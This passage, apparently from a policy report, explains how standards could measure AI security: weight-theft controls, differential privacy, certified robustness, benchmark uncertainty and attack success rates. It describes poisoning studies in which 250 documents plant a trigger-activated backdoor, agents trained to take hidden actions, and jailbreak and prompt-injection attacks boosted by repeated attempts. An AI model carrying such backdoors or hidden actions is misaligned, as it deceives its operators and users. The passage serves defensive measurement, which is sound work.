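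A numerical cap on a server's outgoing traffic suits models particularly well because their files are so large. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and the operator caps outgoing traffic at 10 megabits a second. A thief who breaks in would need more than nine days to copy the weights over that connection, which gives the operator time to notice. An assessor can check the cap in a few minutes.

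These controls do little to stop an authorized user from copying the model from its answers. Encrypting the stored file doesn't help once an attacker controls the server that decrypts it.

### RAND's security levels

In a 2024 report for RAND, a nonprofit research institution, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed a way to grade the security of model weights, which a list of controls alone doesn't do. They defined five levels, SL1 to SL5. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, they identified 38 distinct ways to attack and estimated which attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states, could use each one. For each level, they recommend a preliminary set of controls that should roughly achieve it.

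The levels form an ordinal scale, which ranks them but doesn't measure the distance between them. SL4 is stronger than SL2 but can't be called twice as strong, and averaging two data centres' levels is meaningless. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is also ordinal, but anyone can place a mineral on it with a scratch test. There is no comparable test for SL5, which *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines as a posture that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions. A laboratory can't hire one of those institutions to test its defences, so an assessor has to check whether the recommended controls are in place and trust that they are enough.

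Two documents from 2026 build on the 2024 levels. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the first revision of a standard for SL5, and it concentrates on measures that take years to plan, such as buildings and hardware. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's approach to the know-how behind AI systems, with 44 ways to attack and five levels of its own. A traffic cap does little to protect this know-how, because some insights can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The paper leaves each organisation to decide which insights need protection, so it defines levels without setting a required minimum.

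### Differential privacy

The confidentiality of training data has a much better measure. Suppose the provider of the applicant-ranking program trained it on past job applications. A manager at another company suspects that one of his engineers has been trying to leave, so he studies how the program responds to her CV to guess whether her application was in the training data. This is called membership inference. The true positive rate of his method is the share of people in the data whom he flags, and the false positive rate is the share of people outside it whom he flags.

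Differential privacy limits how far apart these two rates can be. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for NIST, define it by comparing two datasets that differ only in one person's data. A process satisfies ε-differential privacy if no outcome is more than e^ε times as likely with one dataset as with the other. The provider usually achieves this by adding random noise during training. The manager's decision to flag the engineer depends on the outcome of that process, so the same factor limits his success:

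true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

The last term, δ, is a small allowance for cases in which the main guarantee fails. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, a method that wrongly flags 1% of outsiders (its false positive rate) can correctly flag at most about 2.7% of the real applicants (its true positive rate).

With ε = 8, the formula gives 2,981%, which is above 100% and so sets no limit. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) also gives a second bound, 1 − e^−ε × (1 − false positive rate − δ), which lowers the limit to 99.97%. The table shows the lower of the two bounds, with δ set to zero. Its last column follows from the same definition, under which the attacker's odds of being right can grow by a factor of at most e^ε.

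| ε | Highest true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate | Highest confidence for an attacker who started at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 88% |
| 4 | 55% | 98% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

Even ε = 1, which researchers generally regard as strong, could let the manager go from an even guess to 73% confidence.

The bound holds whatever the attacker knows and whatever method he uses, including methods nobody has invented yet. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues call this formal evidence (*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, 2026). A failed attack is weaker evidence because it shows only that this attack found nothing.

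Real attacks may not reach the high limit that a large ε allows. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) cites work by the US Census Bureau in which a larger ε still gave some protection against an attack. But when ε is that large, the evidence for privacy comes from the test rather than the mathematical proof. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) criticises developers who use very large values, sometimes above 50, and call the data protected without testing it. At ε = 50, the factor e^ε is about 5 × 10²¹.

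### Why "ε no greater than 1" is not enough

A standard that specified only "ε no greater than 1" would leave several ways around the requirement, including the choice of a large δ. Near and Darais point out that if δ is greater than 1/n, a process can satisfy the definition while picking one person at random from a dataset of n people and publishing that person's data in full. With a million applicants, a δ of 0.00001 is large enough to allow this.

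The guarantee also depends on the unit of privacy. If it covers a single application and the engineer applied three times, the combined guarantee weakens from ε = 1 to ε = 3, and the ceiling on the true positive rate rises from 2.7% to about 20%. Near and Darais consider the unit in many ways more important to real-world privacy than ε, and recommend protecting all of a person's data by default.

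The same protection can also be reported with different values of ε. The Census Bureau used a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy for its 2020 redistricting data, then converted the guarantee to ε = 19.61 with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Terada and colleagues show that the converted pair sets almost no limit on an attacker with a 1% false positive rate, while the original guarantee is as strong at that rate as ε = 4.25. A standard with a limit of ε = 5 could therefore pass or fail the same data, depending on which figure it used. Even 4.25 is not very reassuring, since it allows that attacker a true positive rate of up to about 70%.

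A usable requirement would have to specify all of these. *We Need a Standard* (2025) reports that experts named nine categories of information for describing a differential privacy guarantee, including ε and δ, the unit of privacy, the mechanism and the results of empirical tests.

### How NIST evaluates such claims

NIST published the final version of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) as SP 800-226 in March 2025. The guidelines arrange the parts of a guarantee in a pyramid. In the 2023 draft, ε is at the top, followed by the unit of privacy. Below them are the correctness of the algorithms, the security of the system and, at the bottom, the exposure of data during collection. Each layer depends on the ones beneath it, so an evaluator has to examine them all. If somebody steals the original job applications from a badly protected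 server, the noise in the trained model no longer matters.

In the draft, Near and Darais describe ε ≤ 1 as a conservative setting that gives strong protection in most cases. They say the protection is less clear at larger values, although many organisations have used values up to 20, and they don't set a maximum. They present the guidelines as a first step towards a standard that would prescribe parameter settings and allow certification. When NIST announced the final version, it still described a lack of standards as an obstacle, and co-author Gary Howarth said there was no simple answer to how to balance privacy with usefulness.

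An assessor can't determine ε from a finished model, because ε describes the process that produced the model. She has to inspect the training code, confirm that it adds the right amount of noise, and check the calculation of the total ε. Near and Darais warn against custom implementations for this reason and recommend well-tested libraries.

Attacks can still expose false claims. If a provider claims ε = 1 with a negligible δ, and an attack reliably flags 20% of the people in the data at a 1% false positive rate, the claim is wrong. If the attack fails, the claim may be true or the attack may be weak.

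Differential privacy also doesn't prevent conclusions about a person that don't depend on her own data. If the program has learned that engineers with five years' service usually look for another job, the manager can suspect his engineer of looking whether or not she ever applied.

### Certified robustness: how far an image can change

A different kind of proof deals with evasion, in which an attacker alters the input to a trained model. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to turn an image classifier that works well on images with random noise into one with a guarantee. The new classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the original classifier on every copy, and returns the most common label.

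The guarantee depends on how clearly that label wins. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the answer stays the same for any change to the image smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so R is about 0.64. The distance is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every colour value.

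This is enough for a performance requirement. A drafter could require a classifier to label a stated share of test images correctly, with a guaranteed radius R of at least 0.5 around each one. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at that radius on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and researchers have since improved the method. More noise increases R for the same vote but makes the images harder to recognise, so a larger guaranteed radius tends to mean lower accuracy.

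The procedure involves measurement uncertainty because a laboratory has to estimate pA from a sample of noisy copies. Suppose it wants 99.9% confidence, uses σ = 0.5 and assumes that any vote the winner might not get goes to the runner-up. If it tests 100 copies and they all get the same label, it can certify a radius of about 0.75. If it tests 10,000 and they all agree, it can certify about 1.6. The classifier is the same in both cases, so a standard would have to specify the number of copies as well as the radius.

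A radius of 0.64 is also a very small change. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. If each value runs from 0 to 1, an attacker who spreads the change evenly can move each one by less than half a step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Confining the change to a sticker 20 pixels square lets the attacker move each value inside it by about five steps, which is barely visible. Changing a single pixel from black to white is a distance of 1.73, which falls outside the guarantee, as does nearly any real sticker on a stop sign.

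The guarantee applies to one image at a time, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) explains, so a certificate for one photograph of a stop sign doesn't cover another taken from a different angle. Distance is an imperfect measure even for images, because shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can move it far in Euclidean distance, although a person would hardly notice. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes, as well as negative results on what smoothing can achieve.

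### ISO/IEC 24029

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a series on the robustness of neural networks, the kind of model behind both image classifiers and chatbots. The first part, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report on existing methods. The second part, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is a standard on how to select, apply and manage formal methods, which prove a property for every input in a stated range, whereas a test tries only some of those inputs.

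A simple formal method works through the network layer by layer, calculating a range that must contain each unit's output. For example, if a unit computes 2x − y, where x is between 0.4 and 0.6 and y is between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1, so it is positive for every input in those ranges. The calculated ranges tend to grow wider than the true ones, and in a large network they can become so wide that the proof fails even though the network is robust. Smoothing avoids this problem by treating the network as a black box, but there is a small chance that its certificate is wrong.

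In the introduction to the second part of *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, ISO/IEC says that statistical analysis is enough to demonstrate robustness but not to prove it. A third part, which will cover statistical methods, was still a draft when the vote on it closed on 28 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's copy of the document.

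The second part covers method, so a drafter who cites it still has to choose the property, the range of inputs and the pass mark. An engineer could make these choices sensibly for a camera that sorts parts on a production line, where the lighting is fixed and the list of parts is known.

### Why these certificates don't transfer easily to language

Certifying a language model in the same way requires a measure of distance between texts, and there is no agreed measure for differences in meaning. "Delete the message" and "do not delete the message" differ by two words but mean opposite things. "Get rid of that email" shares almost no words with the first sentence but asks for much the same thing. A certificate can instead count changed words and guarantee, for example, that a spam filter's classification stays the same after any three substitutions. That guarantee is precise, but three substitutions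 can turn an invoice into a threat, and then the classification should change.

Language model outputs are also harder to compare. An image classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, so anyone can tell whether its answer has changed. A language model can phrase the same answer in thousands of ways, so a laboratory would need a rule for deciding which phrasings count as the same answer.

Agent hijacking raises a more basic difficulty, because a certificate of this kind assumes that the attacker slightly alters a genuine input. A stranger who sends the email assistant a message with hidden instructions has written the whole message, so there is no original to measure a distance from, and even a perfect measure of distance would not help.

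### Why a percentage is the wrong limit for poisoned data

A percentage, such as "no more than 0.001% of the training data may come from unverified sources", is the wrong kind of limit for data poisoning, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more clean data.

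In every model size tested, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. The model produced gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally. The attack did not succeed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The example limit of 0.001% would therefore stop the attack on the smallest model but not on the largest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads). The smallest model trained on about 12 billion tokens, so the limit would admit about 71 such documents, fewer than the 100 that failed. The largest trained on 260 billion, so it would admit about 1,550, six times as many as the attack needed. Larger models learn from fewer examples, so adding clean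 data does not dilute the poison's effect as a percentage limit assumes.

The finding has limits. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and that the largest model tested was far smaller than the leading ones. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they continued training on clean data alone, a related backdoor slowly weakened. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) has since tracked backdoors through three later stages of training in models of up to 4 billion parameters. These limits are good reasons not to assume that 250 documents could compromise any model on the market, but they aren't reasons to set the limit as a percentage of training data instead.

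A limit on the number of poisoned documents would be hard to set too, because the number depends on the attack. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs meant to make an agent take hidden actions. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but no run succeeded with fewer than 750. An operator also can't count poisoned documents it hasn't recognised. It can count documents with no recorded origin, and a standard could require that number to be zero, although a recorded origin doesn't prove that a document is harmless.

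## How precisely can a benchmark measure a model?

Most of what a language model does comes with no mathematical guarantee, so laboratories measure it with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A program usually does the scoring. If a model gets 80% of the questions right, a laboratory may know that figure to within one percentage point for those questions, but only to within five points for similar questions in general. A drafter setting a pass mark has to decide whether it applies to the benchmark's own questions or to similar questions in general.

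CAISI dealt with benchmarks in two documents in early 2026. AI 800-2 covers how to run them, and AI 800-3 covers how to analyse the results.

### AI 800-2: running the test

CAISI released AI 800-2 as a draft on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. An international network of AI institutes was still citing the draft in July. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for technical staff at companies that develop or deploy AI and at outside evaluators. Its practices are voluntary and fall into three stages.

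In the first stage, evaluators set their objectives and choose benchmarks. Before they pick a test, they should define what they want to measure, which in a high-stakes case may be the system's worst behaviour rather than its average. They should also consider whether the model has already seen the questions in training. The National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations argue in the alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that the highest-stakes decisions come at this stage. The alliance had tested whether language models steer home-buyers by race, and found that existing benchmarks were not built to detect this, so running one more carefully would not have helped.

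In the second stage, evaluators write a protocol, run the test and look for bugs. Models tend to score higher when they can reason for longer, so evaluators should record such settings and keep them comparable. DCOD's *Agents IA : le NIST impose ses premiers standards de sécurité* (2026), an article on a French-language security site, gives the example of a 500,000 weighted-token budget for an agent's input and output. Without a budget, one model could beat another just by using more computing power. Evaluators also choose how many times to ask each question, which greatly affects precision.

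Many benchmarks use a second language model as a judge to grade free-form answers. NFHA found in its housing evaluation that a provider may withdraw the judge model, which breaks the test. A laboratory that repeats the evaluation a year later may have to use a different judge, and if the score changes, it can't easily tell whether the tested model or the judge caused the change.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes several practices from the third stage, analysis and reporting: quantifying uncertainty, considering whether to publish the result for each question as well as the average, and qualifying claims. The draft also lists releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice. It identifies two sources of variation in a score: a model may answer the same question differently next time, and the benchmark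 could have contained different questions.

### AI 800-3: two kinds of accuracy

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), define two measures of performance that differ in whether they count the second source of variation. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all potential questions similar to them.

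A benchmark, like a written driving test, contains only some of the questions that could be asked. A learner who gets 45 out of 50 has scored 90% on that test, but she might know 85% or 95% of everything the examiners could have asked. A language model can also get the same question right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday without having learned or forgotten anything. Even its accuracy on the benchmark's own questions is therefore an estimate, which improves if the laboratory asks every question several times.

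Each measure needs its own 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. The interval for benchmark accuracy only has to allow for variation in the model's answers, because the questions are fixed. The interval for generalised accuracy also has to allow for chance in which questions the benchmark includes.

Evaluators often report one accuracy figure without specifying whether they mean benchmark accuracy or generalised accuracy. They commonly calculate its standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, this method gives a confidence interval that is too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalised accuracy. Running more trials per question can narrow the interval for generalised accuracy.

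### An invented example

Suppose a laboratory gives a model 198 questions, asks each one 10 times, and finds that the model answers correctly 80% of the time. (All the numbers in this example are invented, though 198 is the size of GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions.)

If a model's accuracy is 80%, the variance of a single right-or-wrong result is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. In this example, 0.12 of that is between-question variance, which measures how much the model's success rate differs from one question to another. The other 0.04 is within-question variance, which measures how much its results change when it gets the same question again. So the model usually, but not always, gets the same questions right each time.

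The 95% margins, on either side of 80%, are:

Benchmark accuracy: 1.96 × √(0.04 / (198 × 10)) ≈ 0.9 percentage points

Generalised accuracy: 1.96 × √(0.12 / 198 + 0.04 / (198 × 10)) ≈ 4.9 percentage points

Only the second formula includes the between-question variance, and the laboratory can reduce that variance's effect only by adding questions. The table shows the results for other numbers of questions and trials, assuming the two variances stay the same.

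| Questions | Trials of each | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 1.8 points | 9.8 points |
| 198 | 1 | 2.8 points | 5.6 points |
| 198 | 10 | 0.9 points | 4.9 points |
| 198 | 100 | 0.3 points | 4.8 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.4 points | 2.2 points |
| 5,000 | 10 | 0.2 points | 1.0 points |

Going from 10 trials to 100 costs ten times as much but narrows the margin for generalised accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. A laboratory still needs more than one trial per question to separate the two variances and calculate the 2.8 in the second row.

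If a standard set the pass mark at 78%, the model would pass on benchmark accuracy, where the interval is 79.1% to 80.9%. On generalised accuracy, the interval of 75.1% to 84.9% includes the pass mark, so the laboratory couldn't tell whether the model had passed. A standard that requires only "at least 78% accuracy on this benchmark" doesn't specify which kind of accuracy it means, so the laboratory has to choose.

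The same thing happens when a buyer compares two models. Suppose a second model scores 78% on the same questions and has similar variances. The margin on the two-point difference in benchmark accuracy is a little over one point, so the first model is better on these questions. For generalised accuracy, the margin depends on the extent to which the same questions are hard for both models. If their success rates across the questions have a correlation of 0.75, the margin is nearly four points, so the second model could easily be as good as the first on similar questions.

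Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 leading language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. NIST notes that, on GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Published rankings often separate models by a point or two, and many of those gaps may disappear with a new set of questions.

The invented margin of 4.9 points is realistic. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared developers' own GPQA-Diamond scores with its independent measurements, which had standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points for seven of the models, or margins of about 4 to 6 points. The developers' figures for these models were all within one standard error of Epoch AI's, but with errors this large the comparison would probably have missed a two-point exaggeration.

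### What a mixed model adds

Simple averages are enough to calculate both kinds of accuracy. Keller and colleagues also demonstrate generalised linear mixed models (GLMMs), which other fields use widely and AI evaluators seldom do. A GLMM doesn't predict accuracy directly. It predicts the log-odds of a correct answer, meaning the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. In the simplest version:

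log-odds of a correct answer = capability of the model − difficulty of the question

If a model has an 80% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty, the odds are 4 to 1 and the log-odds are about 1.39. On a question one unit harder, the log-odds fall to 0.39 and the chance to about 60%. On a question one unit easier, the chance rises to about 92%. The GLMM is called "mixed" because it treats the two terms differently. It treats the models as the specific ones the laboratory wants to compare, and the questions as random draws from a larger population, usually with difficulties that follow a bell curve. This assumption lets the laboratory draw conclusions about questions it did not ask.

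On GPQA-Diamond, the GLMM gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy to simple averaging, with narrower intervals. It also estimated each question's difficulty. The chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and a question's estimated difficulty was only weakly related to the difficulty label its writer had given it. Some of the labels may be wrong, or different things may be hard for people and language models. In either case, a drafter shouldn't rely on the labels to build an "expert-level" test for models.

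A GLMM can also separate inconsistency between trials of the same question from differences between questions, which average scores don't show. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged about 83% on both a task with word problems about small tables and a task about whether logical arguments are valid. The models' results on the same question were more consistent from trial to trial in the table task, while their results varied less from question to question in the logic task.

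These benefits depend on the extra assumptions being roughly right. NIST adds that GLMMs offer some ways to check them. The most important assumption, that the benchmark's questions are a random sample of all possible ones, is harder to check, because people write the questions they can think of. If the question writers all avoided a type of question that the model is bad at, the estimate of generalised accuracy will be too high, and the confidence interval won't reveal this.

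CAISI already uses a related method. In an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, NIST (2026) plotted the overall capabilities of US and Chinese models on a scale where 400 points mean a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points stronger has a 91% chance. CAISI's full report has an appendix on item response theory, the method from educational testing that puts people and exam questions on one scale. Such a scale allows useful comparisons even between models that have taken different tests, but a standards drafter could not say what a model with a score of, for example, 1,500 points can do.

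Other researchers have begun to use GLMMs too. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) fits them to repeated answers to the same prompts under different conditions. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) fits one to yes-or-no answers that language models gave about 200 research papers, and finds no evidence that four of the models differ from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. But the outcome in this GLMM is the answer itself, so two models that said yes equally often, but about different papers, would look the same.

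### Questions the model has already seen

A confidence interval also doesn't account for contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on the benchmark's questions or answers. Contamination can be accidental, because developers collect training text from the internet, where many benchmarks are public.

Suppose 40 of the 198 questions in the invented example had leaked into the training data. The model gets all 40 right and 75% of the others, for an overall score of 80%. That score is correct for these questions, but the model's accuracy on similar questions it hasn't seen is 75%, just below the interval of 75.1% to 84.9%. Running more trials would make the laboratory more confident in the 80% figure without correcting for the leak.

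According to DCOD, one precaution in AI 800-2 is the "canary string", a unique sequence of characters that a benchmark's developers put in its files. If a model can complete the string, it has probably trained on those files. Failing to complete it doesn't show that the model hasn't trained on the questions, because somebody may have copied them to another website without the string.

Keeping the questions secret is a stronger precaution. NIST (2026) published the road map for its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) on 24 July 2026. Data providers give NIST an original dataset that others can't access and a task to perform on it. Developers submit their models, NIST runs the tests in a closed environment, and a public leaderboard shows the scores with their uncertainty. Participation is voluntary.

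AITE launched with only three tests and results from one model. NIST plans to expand it in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tasks and datasets, but has given no dates. NIST (2026) describes the first three tasks as image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so none of them measures resistance to attack. NIST also warns in its *FAQs* that results should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks. The warning is sensible for a few specialised tests, and it means that secrecy doesn't make benchmark accuracy the same as generalised accuracy.

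CAISSI, as CAISI is now called, has its own secret test, DualChem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the company Scale AI developed the test with the centre, and that the best of roughly 30 models scored about 67% on its 600 chemistry questions. Max Fenkell of Scale AI said the developers had kept the data away from models because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests.

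If a standard uses secret test questions, outsiders can't check them for mistakes, and somebody has to keep them secret for years while testing every new model. A developer that can submit many versions and keep the one with the highest score can also gradually fit its model to the test without ever reading it. A standard that relies on hidden questions would probably need a limit on submissions and a regular supply of new questions.

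### What the International Network covers, and what it leaves out

The institutes that were still citing AI 800-2 in July belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to NIST, they had reached a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations in San Diego in December 2025.

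*Best Practice*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, applies much of AI 800-2 to outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks. Much of its advice is about capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings until a model shows what it can do. Evaluators who make these adjustments using the same questions they report results on will inflate the score. The Network therefore suggests setting aside a few questions for exploration, using 70% to 80% for tuning, and keeping the remaining 20% to 30% for the final result.

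Following this advice on a small benchmark reduces precision. A quarter of 198 questions is about 50, for which the first row of the table gives a margin of 9.8 points on generalised accuracy. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions is usually what matters. An evaluator with only 198 questions may do better to tune on a different benchmark.

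The document also explains why two careful laboratories may get different scores for the same model. Answers can vary even at "temperature zero", the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because of how a provider processes queries in batches. Providers can also run the same model with different limits on text length, or with less precise weights to save money. A test method that specified only the model and the benchmark would not control for these differences.

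The Network's members agreed on this much only by keeping to a narrow subject. Their document does not cover:

- safeguard testing, or red teaming
- agentic evaluations, which test systems that use tools and carry out long tasks
- expert capability assessment, which needs specialists to judge whether a system works at a professional level
- propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
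- human uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves what a person can do
- open-world evaluations, an emerging field
- how evaluators should build their own tests
- how to interpret the results

The Network says it may address the first six exclusions in future publications. They include most of what a security standard would need. For example, a standard to limit agent hijacking would need both red teaming and agentic evaluation. The last exclusion is also serious, because it means the ten governments have agreed on how to produce a score but not on what to conclude from it. AI 800-2 has a full stage on analysis and reporting, while the Network's document has sections only for the first two stages and a brief instruction to report uncertainty.

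NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until 6 October, sets out a broader method. It has four stages for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals, and it applies to agents as well as models. A hospital may learn more about its own system from a customised assessment than from a benchmark, but the results will be harder to compare with those of other organisations.

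### Whether the system does the same thing twice

For agents, the Network refers evaluators to several other works, including *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University. "Reliability" here means a property of the system, not of the measurement. The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs and scored them on twelve metrics. In their comment on AI 800-2, they urged NIST to make reliability a separate objective alongside capability.

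The twelve metrics cover four properties of an agent: consistency (whether it behaves the same way each time), robustness (whether it still works when conditions change), predictability (whether it can predict when it is likely to fail), and safety (how bad its failures are).

The researchers' measure of consistent outcomes can distinguish between agents with the same average accuracy. They run each task several times, calculate the share of successes p, and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, the maximum. An agent that succeeds on four runs out of five on every task also has 80% accuracy, but it scores only 0.36. A company can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but the second may fail on any task.

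This metric equals 1 minus four times the within-question variance, so the model in the invented example, with a variance of 0.04, has a consistency of 0.84. A laboratory that follows AI 800-3 and runs several trials therefore already has the data to calculate it. But the metric can't serve as a pass mark on its own, because an agent that fails every task every time also scores 1.

According to Princeton University, accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents often handled real technical faults well, such as an unresponsive service, but had trouble when someone reworded a request. The researchers call these findings preliminary and note that they come from a limited set of benchmarks. They also recommend their own framework to NIST, but the case for repeated runs doesn't depend on it. The draft treats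 the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

The researchers also found that some answer keys were wrong in τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. As a result, an agent that solved a task and was rightly confident could be scored as overconfident. When the researchers removed the known errors, predictability scores improved for almost every agent. Standards drafters would need a benchmark with far fewer errors to set a pass mark for predictability than to set one for accuracy.

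The safety metrics cover rule violations by agents, such as charging a customer the wrong amount. One metric is the share of tasks with no violation. The other covers only the tasks with violations. It weights the worst violation in each task at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity, then subtracts the average weight from 1. An agent with one high-severity violation in 1,000 tasks therefore scores 0.999 on the first metric and 0 on the second, while an agent with low-severity violations in 500 of the tasks scores 0.5 on the first and 0.75 on the second. Which agent is safer depends on whether the high-severity violation was a large refund or a deleted database.

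## What does an attack success rate tell the writer of a standard?

A benchmark uses the same questions for every model, while an attacker can keep searching for questions that a particular model gets wrong. Laboratories usually report the outcome as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. A pass mark based on this rate, such as "no more than 1% of attacks may succeed", means very little unless the standard also fixes the test conditions. Researchers testing one current model, Claude Sonnet 5, have reported rates from 0% to 45%, depending on what the attacker wanted and how many attempts the researchers allowed.

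### The conditions behind the number

One laboratory could report that 2% of attacks on the email assistant succeed and another that 40% do, and both could be right. To compare the figures, a reader needs to know what the attackers knew, how many attempts they had, which tasks they tried, who judged the results, and what number each laboratory divided by.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and both tests measure it accurately. Most of their examples are jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its owner's rules, but the reasoning also applies to agent hijacking.

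What the attacker knows about a defence can change the success rate even when everything else stays the same. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran an automated attack against a published defence. It succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

The number of attempts can greatly affect an attack success rate. One study reported that its new jailbreak method worked on 89% of harmful requests, compared with 31% for an older method. Chouldechova and colleagues note that the study judged the older method on a single response to each request, and the new one on the most promising of 392 responses. If a request has a 1% chance of success each time, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They also sent plain harmful requests to an older model, Llama 2 7B, 50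 times each, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of 17 published methods had scored 88% on that model with about as many tries. The judges used to score the two results were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but repeated attempts probably account for some of the best method's success.

Attack success rates have to be measured on tasks where success is actually bad. A study of jailbreaks reported success rates above 80% for requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests and found that answering one would clearly break the developer's policy, answering seven might, and answering two clearly would not. A laboratory also needs a baseline with no attack, because a model sometimes does what the attacker wants anyway. On one task in *LongPIBench* (2026), a prompt injection benchmark, this happened 3% of the time.

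The judge is the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. Let TPR be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the laboratory will report:

reported rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems, A and B, that both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of the outcomes for each, but the measured rate is 46% for A and 60% for B. This happens if the judge counts 76% of the successful attacks and 16% of the failed attacks on A as successes, compared with 90% and 30% for B. On real data, *INFUSE* (2026), another prompt injection benchmark, gives an average success rate of 19.6% when a language model is the judge and 15.4% when a fixed rule is.

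False alarms distort the measured success rate most when the true rate is low, and a pass mark would be set at a low rate. If attacks succeed 0.5% of the time, and the judge recognises 90% of the successes but counts 1% of the failures as successes, the laboratory will report about 1.4%, and the system would fail a 1% limit that it meets.

### CAISI's hijacking experiments

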